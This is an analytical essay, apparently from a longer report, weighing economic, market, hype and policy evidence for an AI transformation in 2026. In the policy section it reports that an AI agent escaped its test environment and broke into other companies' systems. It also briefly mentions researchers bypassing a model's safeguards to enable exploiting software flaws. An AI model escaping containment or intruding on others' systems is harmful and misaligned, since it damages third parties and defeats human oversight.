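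AI contributed to growth mostly because companies were spending on it. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment, which includes computers, rose at an annual rate of 37.4%. GDP includes the construction of a data center whether or not anyone later uses it profitably. Imported chips add nothing to GDP when companies buy them, because statisticians subtract imports. Consumer spending also contributed to growth, and The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) attributes most of it to richer households whose shares had gained value.

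Workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income that the economy generates. According to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, 2026 will probably be the first year since 1929 with a share below half. This result fits Nordhaus's model best, but the share has been falling for most of the time since 1970, when it peaked at about 58%. Economists attribute the decline to cheaper computing, imports, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the rise of very large, productive companies. Part of the decline only reflects how income is classified, because partners at law firms and hedge funds often receive their income as business profits.

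The recent fall has been steeper, and higher profits explain much of it. Before-tax profits reached a record 13.2% of domestic income, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. Technology companies earned much of this from the construction of AI data centers, and they employ few people for their size. Hindustan Times also quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who thinks AI could be lowering labor's share by taking over tasks that well-paid people used to do. That could happen even if AI hadn't yet raised productivity or reduced the number of jobs.

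If the economy were following Nordhaus's simulation, wages would also be growing faster and faster. But hourly pay rose only 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, less than half as fast as productivity.

Falling computing prices are a poor warning sign by themselves. Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet the American economy never came close to explosive growth in that period. The important test is whether companies buy so much more computing that their total spending on it rises. Computers failed this test from 2000 to 2015, because their share of all business capital fell along with their prices.

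Information processing equipment has returned to a share of spending on business equipment last seen in the early 2000s, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The AI boom is an obvious cause, but the share is measured in current prices, so a shortage that makes chips more expensive would also raise it. A rise caused by higher prices would show strong demand for AI, but Nordhaus's mechanism depends on computing continuing to get cheaper.

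The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators, three of them from Nordhaus's list. On July 1, 2026, it rated two as "strong evidence" of a transformation, four as "mild" and six as "neutral". The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. The lab rated growth in output and productivity as neutral.

These ratings use an unusual baseline, which assumes that each indicator's trend went flat in 2010. The researchers estimated the trend and normal fluctuations up to 2019, then compared the latest value with simulations from that baseline. A value above 95% of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence, and one between 80% and 95% counts as mild. An indicator can therefore be rated "strong" just by continuing to rise at its old rate, as both of the strong ones did. They show a steady trend toward an economy that relies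 more on capital, but no trend break.

Stanford's researchers left out Nordhaus's test of whether capital grows faster than output because they weren't sure which way the ratio of capital to output should move. It might rise if companies build up capital before it raises output much, but it could fall in a fully automated economy, where each unit of capital could produce more and more. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, while the researchers think it would eventually fall.

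### Three studies of young workers

National totals can hide large effects on small groups, so economists have looked for early damage among people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* reports that employment trends were correlated with the use of AI to automate tasks, but not with its use to help people do them.

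The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in total employment in those occupations. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada. Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

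These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Hiring can fall while employment stays level if fewer people leave their jobs. The Canadian result is the hardest to attribute to AI, since a weak job market could reduce hiring in every kind of occupation. AI-exposed occupations could also have lost more young workers for reasons other than AI. In Fortune (2026), the economist Stephen Brown attributes earlier job cuts in technology to overhiring during the pandemic, but thinks AI explains why the industry's output has kept growing with fewer workers.

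Even if AI caused the whole American gap, national employment figures would barely change. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in Stanford's sample when ChatGPT came out. A 19% shortfall across all of those jobs would equal 1.4% of total employment, and the actual effect would be smaller because most of these workers were not in highly exposed jobs.

### Revolutions that growth figures missed

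Nordhaus expected an approaching singularity to produce warning signals long before it arrived. But the British industrial revolution, the usual standard for a transformative technology, produced very weak ones.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated Britain's historical growth. They estimated that output per person grew by about 0.17% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 0.5% from 1800 to 1830, about a third of earlier estimates. Growth had been about 0.3% a year from 1700 to 1760, so an economist in 1800 with perfect statistics would have seen growth slow during the first four decades of the industrial revolution, and Nordhaus's productivity test would have given a negative result.

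Growth was slow partly because the industries that changed most, such as cotton spinning, were small at first. If an industry makes up 2% of an economy, doubling its output raises the total by only 2%. Britain was also feeding a rapidly growing population and fighting long wars. Some historians think Crafts and Harley underestimated how many industries were improving. Peter Temin, for instance, pointed out that Britain exported a wide range of manufactured goods. But even the older, higher estimates of growth never exceeded 2% a year in this period.

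Electricity took decades to affect productivity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) explains that the first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, and their share reached about half only around 1920. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so owners crowded the machines into tall buildings near it. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and built single-story factories around the flow of work. David linked this change to about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

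Robert Solow complained in 1987 that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offer one explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a company adopts a technology like computers, it spends heavily on training, new procedures and reorganization. Statisticians count the hours employees spend on this work, but mostly don't treat the results as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later.

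Imagine a company with 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year everyone returns to normal work, and the redesign lets them produce 105 units. Measured productivity rises by 17%, though the company is only 5% more productive than when it started. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting this kind of computer-related investment would have put American productivity 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017.

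Supporters of the J-curve can also use it to excuse disappointing results indefinitely, unless they say when the rise should begin. Erik Brynjolfsson did so in February 2026. According to Fortune, he estimated that productivity had risen about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and wrote that the economy was moving into the "harvest phase". The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3%, and growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was lower still. This is mild evidence against a rise that began in 2025, though it doesn't rule out a later one.

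Growth was slow early in two great transformations, so weak growth figures don't rule out a third. They don't make one more likely either, since most periods of slow growth weren't followed by a transformation.

### The case that the effect is small because the technology is weak

Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, gives the best-known estimate of a small effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital can't explain. To a first approximation, the gain equals the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over or improves, multiplied by the average cost saving on each:

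$$0.199\times0.23\times0.144\approx0.0066$$

The first number is the share of tasks that AI could affect. The second is the fraction of those tasks that firms would find profitable to give to AI within ten years. The third is the saving in total costs that results from cutting labor costs by about 27%. The result is a gain of 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

The calculation was reasonable for the AI of early 2024, but two of its inputs are now out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where a company often had to build a separate system for each task, while a single language model can handle many tasks. The 27% came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people write or answer customers. The Remote Labor Index shows that agents can now finish some freelance projects alone.

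Replacing those inputs changes the answer a great deal. If firms use AI for half of the exposed tasks and save half of the labor costs, the gain is 2.7% over ten years. If AI can also affect twice as many tasks, and firms use it for all of them, the gain is nearly 11%, or about 1% a year. That would be similar to the American productivity boom of the late 1990s. It would still be far below 20% growth a year, because in this calculation AI produces only a one-time saving on existing work.

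Explosive growth requires AI that speeds up invention, including the invention of better AI. Acemoglu deliberately left this effect out, and thought it was unlikely to be large within ten years. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is evidence against that view for at least one industry. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence, since most have no immediate commercial use.

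The shallow use of AI so far supports Acemoglu's skepticism better than the small effect on national productivity does. At this level of use, a powerful technology and a weak one would have almost the same effect, so the small effect is weak evidence of which kind AI is. If AI assisted 30% of working hours and made each a quarter more productive, the level of productivity would be about 7.5% higher. If usage reached that level and no such gain appeared, Acemoglu's case would be much stronger.

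### What interest rates suggest investors expect

Bond prices depend on what investors expect, so they could respond to a transformation years before output does. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone, so they will lend money only at a high interest rate. If enough investors held either belief, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

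A simplified version of the standard model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose investors think there is a probability $p$ that, within $T$ years, they will be either so rich that extra money is almost worthless to them or dead. A bond that pays out at the end of that time is useful to them only in the other cases, so its price falls by at most a fraction $p$. The yearly interest rate then rises by at most

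$$\Delta r=-\frac{\ln(1-p)}{T}$$

A widespread belief that transformation has a 10% chance raises the rate on a ten-year bond by up to 1.1 percentage points. A 35% chance raises it by up to 4.3 points, and a 50% chance by up to 6.9. The test can therefore detect a widespread belief that transformation is likely, but could easily miss a belief that it has a 10% chance.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses the rates on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. In July 2026, the lab described these rates as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution" and rated them as mild evidence. In June it had used the same words but rated them as neutral, so the change was probably small. If most bond investors shared the AI Futures Project's lowest estimate, a 35% chance of AI beating top experts before 2028, and expected explosive growth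 or extinction to follow within the decade, rates could have risen by about four percentage points, enough to be easily noticed.

Smaller increases in interest rates have more ordinary explanations. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that investors expected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise rates in December and again in early 2027 because strong demand was driving up prices. Heavy borrowing to build data centers can also raise rates, since lenders who don't expect a singularity can still charge more when many companies want loans at once.

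The theory that interest rates rise when investors expect transformative AI is also open to dispute, because it assumes that they expect to share in the new wealth. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down despite their belief in a coming transformation. Investors who think bonds are mispriced also have little incentive to correct the error. Betting on higher rates can lose money for years, and the winnings are worth very little if rates finally rise because everyone is becoming rich or about to die.

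Low rates could also mean that investors are wrong. Most experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and bond traders may have underestimated AI as well. A sharp rise in real rates without high inflation or heavy borrowing would be good evidence that investors had come to expect a transformation, but they could be wrong about that too.

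## Reading hype, investment and government action

Interest rates show only indirectly what investors expect from AI. Headlines, share prices, open letters and new laws are easier to see, and many people who call AI a revolution cite them. These signals record how people respond to AI, so an analyst has to find out what prompted the response. It could be something an AI model has done, but it could also be a rival's budget or other people's excitement.

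### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known model of how attention to a technology changes is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. The curve begins with a breakthrough or public demonstration, and publicity lifts expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". When products disappoint, interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment". It then recovers slowly as users learn what the technology is good for, and levels off once the technology is in ordinary use. Gartner offers the curve to companies as a guide to adopting new technologies.

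Gerard, a critic of the model, objects that Gartner presents this curve like a natural law without empirical studies to support it, and that it ignores technologies that don't fit. If technologies did follow the curve, a collapse in enthusiasm would be a reason to expect a recovery. But people promoting a failed technology can always claim that it is only in the trough.

Researchers who checked the curve found little support for it. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors in *Comparing technological hype cycles* and found that their patterns of hype varied a lot. The investor Michael Mullany (2016) reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. More than 50 of the 200 or so technologies appeared in only one year, and few moved along the curve as Gartner draws it. The Economist estimated in 2024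 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

By that estimate, a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover. But there is no standard way to measure expectations, so these results depend partly on whether researchers count news articles, patents or something else.

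AI is also too broad to have one position on the curve. Stringham (2026) argues in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* that AI powers many tools, each at a different stage. Stringham, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, thinks chatbots are past their peak and much of the hype has moved to agents. Gartner has predicted that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. That would fit a trough, but companies also cancel projects that use well-established technology, so the figure is weak evidence unless we know the normal cancellation rate.

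### When several hypes peak together

Hype cycles "converge" when expectations for several technologies, such as AI chips, software agents, robots and AI drug discovery, peak at the same time. This looks more impressive than a single hype cycle. If excitement rose in the same year in four fields with different researchers and customers, a natural explanation would be a general-purpose technology improving all of them.

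Suppose each field has a one-in-five chance of being at a peak in any given year. If the fields were independent, all four would peak together with a probability of $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, which is 9.3 bits of surprise. But if the peaks come from a wave of investment that arrives one year in five and brings all four fields to a peak, the probability is 20%, or 2.3 bits, so the coincidence is not very surprising.

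These four fields share sources of money and publicity. A fund that has raised money for AI can invest in all of them, and a drug company that uses machine learning can attract investors by calling itself an AI company. If hype in the four fields has an average correlation of 0.7, the formula for correlated forecasters gives a rough estimate of only 1.3 independent signals.

Choosing the fields afterward weakens the evidence further. Gartner (2025) advertises more than 130 hype cycles, each covering many technologies, so someone looking for four simultaneous peaks could probably find them in any year. An analyst should name the fields in advance and look for results that money and publicity can't easily produce. A drug's success in a large clinical trial is good evidence, whoever paid for the trial. If factories keep buying robots after the subsidies end, that is better evidence than a rise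 in robot companies' share prices.

### Why a bubble doesn't refute a revolution

In a bubble, share prices rise far above their earlier level and then collapse. Critics of AI often treat signs of a bubble as evidence that the technology is overrated. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which prices can rise and collapse because a technology is succeeding, even though investors are rational.

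The model starts with an "old economy" and a new technology whose effect on productivity nobody knows. Companies try the technology on a small scale and learn from the results. The whole economy adopts it only if the expected gain in productivity, $\hat\psi$, is large enough:

$$\hat\psi\ge-\frac{\ln(1-\kappa)}{A}+\frac{1}{2}(\gamma-1)A\hat\sigma^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of capital lost in switching, $\gamma$ measures how much people dislike risk, and $\hat\sigma$ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. $A$ increases with the time left to benefit from the switch. The first term covers the capital lost in switching, and the second compensates for the risk. In the standard version of the model, the expected gain has to be about 4 percentage points a year, compared with average productivity of 12% under the old technology.

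Good news about the technology raises expected profits, which pushes share prices up. But it also makes adoption by the whole economy more likely. While few companies depend on the technology, investors can protect themselves against its failure by owning shares in others. Once the whole economy is likely to depend on it, its failure would hurt nearly everyone, so investors demand a higher return, which pushes prices down.

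For example, if investors expect a share to pay $100 in ten years and demand a return of 5% a year, it is worth $61 today. If good news raises the expected payment to $120 but they now demand 9%, it is worth only $51. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, share prices rise early in a revolution because the effect on profits is larger, and fall later because the effect on risk is larger. Investors don't see the fall coming, because they don't know in advance that the technology will be widely adopted.

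Internet shares followed this path. The NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. According to Pástor and Veronesi, the economy had adopted the internet by then. The three-year average of annual productivity growth rose from 1% in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004.

American railroad shares fell by 58% between June 1853 and October 1857, while other shares fell by 34%. Yet the railroads grew from 9,021 miles in 1850 to 30,626 in 1860, and by then had taken many passengers from canals and river steamers. The crash of 1857 did not mean that railroads had failed.

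In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) dispute the explanation. They found that the standard version of the model produces a price bubble only if the economy must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can determine whether the technology is adopted immediately or never, so the risk jumps. If companies can adopt it at any time, the risk rises gradually and higher profits outweigh it throughout.

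They also checked whether prices fell while profits were still improving, the pattern that distinguishes this kind of bubble. They didn't find it in the internet crash, because companies' profitability fell along with their share prices. AI companies' profitability and share prices both rose from October 2022 to December 2025.

Gutierrez and Ready's criticism is convincing, but it concerns why prices crashed. Whatever the reason, the internet and the railroads both spread after their investors had lost fortunes, so a crash is poor evidence against a revolution. Nor is a boom in share prices good evidence that one is coming.

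### Spending and doubt in November 2026

Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, so its sales give an idea of how much companies are spending on AI. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Says AI 'Euphoria' Is Over After Fund Managers Cut Tech Exposure* reports that analysts expected the company to announce quarterly revenue of $108.7 billion in November 2026. That is about $435 billion a year. If the chips last five years and their buyers want a 10% return, each year's purchases must bring in about $115 billion annually, after covering electricity and other running costs.

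At the end of 2025, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was running at $30.4 billion a year. If it grew as fast in 2026 as it had in 2025, it would reach about $144 billion. That would cover one year's chips if running costs took less than a fifth of revenue, but the next year's chips would cost another $115 billion. The calculation leaves out buildings and the AI revenue of companies such as Google and Microsoft. Investors can disagree so strongly because the spending makes sense if revenue keeps multiplying but looks reckless if growth slows.

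Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers between November 6 and 12. The table combines Mint's figures with those in Kommersant's *Bank of America*. The previous year's figures come from Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* and another account of the 2025 survey. A "net" share is the percentage of managers who gave one answer minus the percentage who gave the opposite answer. Managers are "overweight" in technology if they hold more of it than their benchmark does.

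| Fund managers' views | November 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are overinvesting (net) | 20% | no figure | 38% |
| An AI bubble is the biggest risk | 45% | 23% | 34% |
| Companies should invest more | 29% | no figure | 16% |
| A big AI spender will announce cuts within six months | no figure | 30% | 52% |
| Overweight in technology shares (net) | no figure | 37% | 12% |

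The drop in technology holdings was the steepest monthly fall since June 2006, and the 38% was a record. An index of chip companies' shares had fallen 27% since early October. The bank's strategist, Michael Hartnett, wrote, "Euphoria on boom & AI over." But only about 3% of the managers expected a recession, and strategists at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs remained optimistic.

Fear of a bubble was more common in November 2025, yet AI continued to improve quickly over the following year, which is one reason not to treat the survey as a measure of the technology. Politics may also have influenced the answers, since Kommersant links the change to the American elections on November 3, in which the president's party lost control of Congress. The managers were judging whether companies would earn back their money, which may not happen even if the technology changes the world.

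Falling share prices could still affect AI progress. Much of AI's improvement has come from growth in computing power, which companies need profits or investors to fund. If the companies that spend the most cut their budgets, AI capabilities could improve more slowly a year or two later. Spending cuts would therefore be better evidence of a coming slowdown than a fall in share prices.

### The false alarm of the 1980s

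In the 1980s, AI attracted money, publicity and government action, but no revolution followed. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to hear its plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. These machines would use many processors at once and draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The ministry hoped they would eventually translate languages, interpret pictures and hold conversations. The project began in 1982, and the government spent more than ¥50 billion on it over about a decade.

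Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, so other governments took the plan seriously. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA wanted a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. Rival American computer companies formed a joint research company, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures. Britain, which had cut its AI research after a critical report in 1973, announced the £350 million Alvey Programme in 1983.

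Businesses were enthusiastic too, largely because of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to choose compatible parts for customers' orders, and it reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI. Many bought expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research.

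The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same programs. Companies also found that expert systems were expensive to maintain. The programs couldn't learn, so staff had to write new rules whenever products or procedures changed, and an unusual case could produce an absurd answer. New managers at DARPA cut its spending on AI. The main phase of Japan's project ended in 1992 with working parallel computers but few customers, and the machines couldn't hold the promised conversations.

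In 1984, several governments had AI programs, rival companies were working together and the industry was booming. An observer could have taken these as evidence of a revolution, but they weren't independent signals. The American and British programs were largely responses to Japan's, which was a plan rather than a result. The one real success, expert systems, worked on narrow problems whose rules people could write down. Nobody had shown that adding more rules would produce the general abilities described in the plans.

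Many of the AI goals of the 1980s were achieved decades later, mostly by other methods. Computers now translate, converse and drive cars. People in the 1980s were wrong about the date and the method, but that doesn't show that excitement about AI is always wrong.

### What a stricter test would require

Avoiding this mistake requires looking at what people gave up and why. Action is better evidence if it requires a significant sacrifice, if rivals take it jointly, and if it responds to something AI has demonstrably done.

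Signing a letter or announcing a committee is weak evidence of what people believe, because both are easy and people do them for many reasons. A company that delays a profitable product is more likely to believe what it says about that product. Joint action is also informative, because a company normally gains when its competitors hold back. If competitors all accept the same limit, they probably share a serious belief about the technology, although they could also be colluding to keep out newcomers.

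The 1980s programs did not meet the condition of demonstrated capability. They were costly and partly joint, but a government that spends because its rival is spending is responding mostly to the rival, not to what AI can do. The analyst should look for an event that outsiders could check, such as a model breaking into a computer system, and then ask whether the government would have acted without it.

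Biologists passed this test in 1974. Researchers had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, and Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. Scientists largely complied until they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, the next year. The technique became the basis of the biotechnology industry. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also passes, but governments opened it for signature only in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and a response that late is of little use for recognizing a revolution early.

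The test also misses revolutions that don't frighten anyone. For example, competing governments never agreed to restrain electric motors or the internet. Passing the test is good evidence that informed people think something exceptional is happening, but failing it is only weak evidence against a revolution.

### Talk in 2026

In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,171 signatures at one count and 1,224 at another. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

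Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the letter as urging the government to slow AI development. As Zvi points out, the letter asks only for ways to coordinate in the future, so people who oppose slowing down now could sign it. The letter is strong evidence that many insiders expect automated AI research to speed up progress, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a loss to prevent that.

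The letter's background included a demonstrated AI capability. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. But the letter relies mainly on a belief that companies "could be close to automating AI research", which was still a forecast.

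OpenAI's Sam Altman didn't sign, but said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its test environments. Pausing required a bigger sacrifice than signing, though the pause was temporary and involved only one company.

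On September 12, Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", KSL reports. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Yet METR's assessment, which ran until late October, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei may have sincerely wanted a slowdown that no company could begin alone, and the July letter describes that pressure. For an analyst, though, the call is only a statement of intent until companies change what they do.

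In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the waiting period became law, a company that believes AI speeds up its research would give up some of that speed.

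David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In this view, the leading companies want rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The suspicion is reasonable, and Altman had warned in July that any agreement must not look like regulatory capture or collusion. But a waiting period would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, so it would protect them less than an expensive licensing process would.

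Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long rejected Amodei's warnings. In June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI and argued that companies should develop it in the open. Both men had financial interests in the debate. A slowdown would make Nvidia's chips less valuable. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and warnings about powerful AI can make its products sound impressive. Neither man's opinion is as informative as an action that goes against his company's interests.

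### Proposals and binding acts

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has the fewest detailed requirements and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

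These proposals show how far political opinion has moved. In June, the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many state laws on AI for three years. But proposals often fail to become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January will have to start again.

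The new Congress may be more active, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. That is a sign of public concern, but it isn't evidence that AI's abilities have changed, since a voter may be worried about electricity bills near a data center. Lawmakers also want tighter controls on chip exports, partly because of allegations that a major Nvidia customer helped get restricted chips to China. As in the 1980s, this pressure to act comes largely from rivalry.

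China proposed its own export controls on October 16. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use them through a website or app, and it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk reports that exporters must already register the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that lasts until the final list takes effect. China's commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but the controls would also keep valuable technology from rivals.

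The clearest binding government action of 2026 came on June 12, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software flaws. Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 approved American organizations use Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on June 30, although Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organizations (AP, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*).

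Some government action falls between a request and an order. In June Trump signed an executive order that lets officials vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described participation as voluntary. Late that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers at the administration's request. The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions* quotes Altman's complaint about "the government picking the customers". A company may not feel free to refuse such a request when a competitor has just lost its best products. In December a White House body called the SI Force told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

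The table applies the stricter test to the main responses.

| Response | Type | Costly? | Joint? | Prompted by demonstrated capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July employee letter | Talk | Hardly | Yes, across companies | Partly |
| Amodei's September call | Talk | Not yet | Other leaders agreed | Partly |
| Three bills in Congress | Proposals | Only if they pass | Some support from both parties | Partly |
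| China's export controls | Mostly a proposal | Somewhat | No | Unclear, with rivalry a likely motive |
| June order on Claude models | Binding | Yes, for 18 days | No | Yes |

None of these passes the whole test. The June order comes closest, but one government imposed it on one company, and it concerned the ability to find software flaws. It is good evidence that AI has become important to cybersecurity, but not that AI is transforming society. Still, the models of 2026 have demonstrated dangerous abilities, whereas governments in the 1980s competed to fund abilities that nobody had demonstrated. The missing evidence is an agreement among rivals to give something up.

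An agreement between the leading American companies to delay specific models, confirmed by outside inspectors, would come much closer to showing that they believe the danger is real. A similar agreement between the United States and China would be even stronger evidence, because neither country would want to give the other an advantage because of a danger it thought was imaginary.

### Whether an agreed alarm will ever sound

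Waiting until everyone agrees that AGI is close could mean waiting too long. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no event before AGI will persuade everyone. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors in the room pretended not to care.

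Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each one checked whether the others were worried while trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem by creating "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows about the alarm and knows that everyone else does too. People can then leave without embarrassment, even though most alarms are false.

Yudkowsky argues that AI has no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people can always explain an achievement away. Many once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue won, researchers mostly learned that chess was easier for a specialized program than they had thought. Even the people building a technology can be wrong about how close they are. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was 50 years away.

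Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. Most of them had been confident that AGI was far off, but after a silence only two answered. This suggests that their confidence didn't come from a detailed model of progress. The essay concludes that people will remain about as uncertain as they are now until AGI is very near, so they should prepare without waiting for a signal.

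Katja Grace (2021) agrees with about half of the essay but doubts that people need an alarm. Grace cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people in a group stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. Societies usually recognize dangers gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. Grace would therefore try to reduce that fear instead of treating the lack of an alarm as the central problem.

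A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that both claims could be true. Alarms may be rare for most dangers, and that may be why societies respond badly to those dangers.

The events of 2026 give each side some support. The July letter looks like the gradual process Grace describes, because its more than 1,000 signatories made it less embarrassing for others to say the same thing. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Opinions have also changed far more than Yudkowsky's picture of lasting uncertainty would suggest. Several forecasting groups have sharply shortened their timelines.

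But Yudkowsky's narrower prediction has held up so far. An AI agent broke into real companies' systems and models solved famous mathematical problems, yet informed people still disagree about whether to slow down. If experts would keep arguing even during a real revolution, their disagreement in December 2026 is very weak evidence against one.

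## Combining the signals into a verdict

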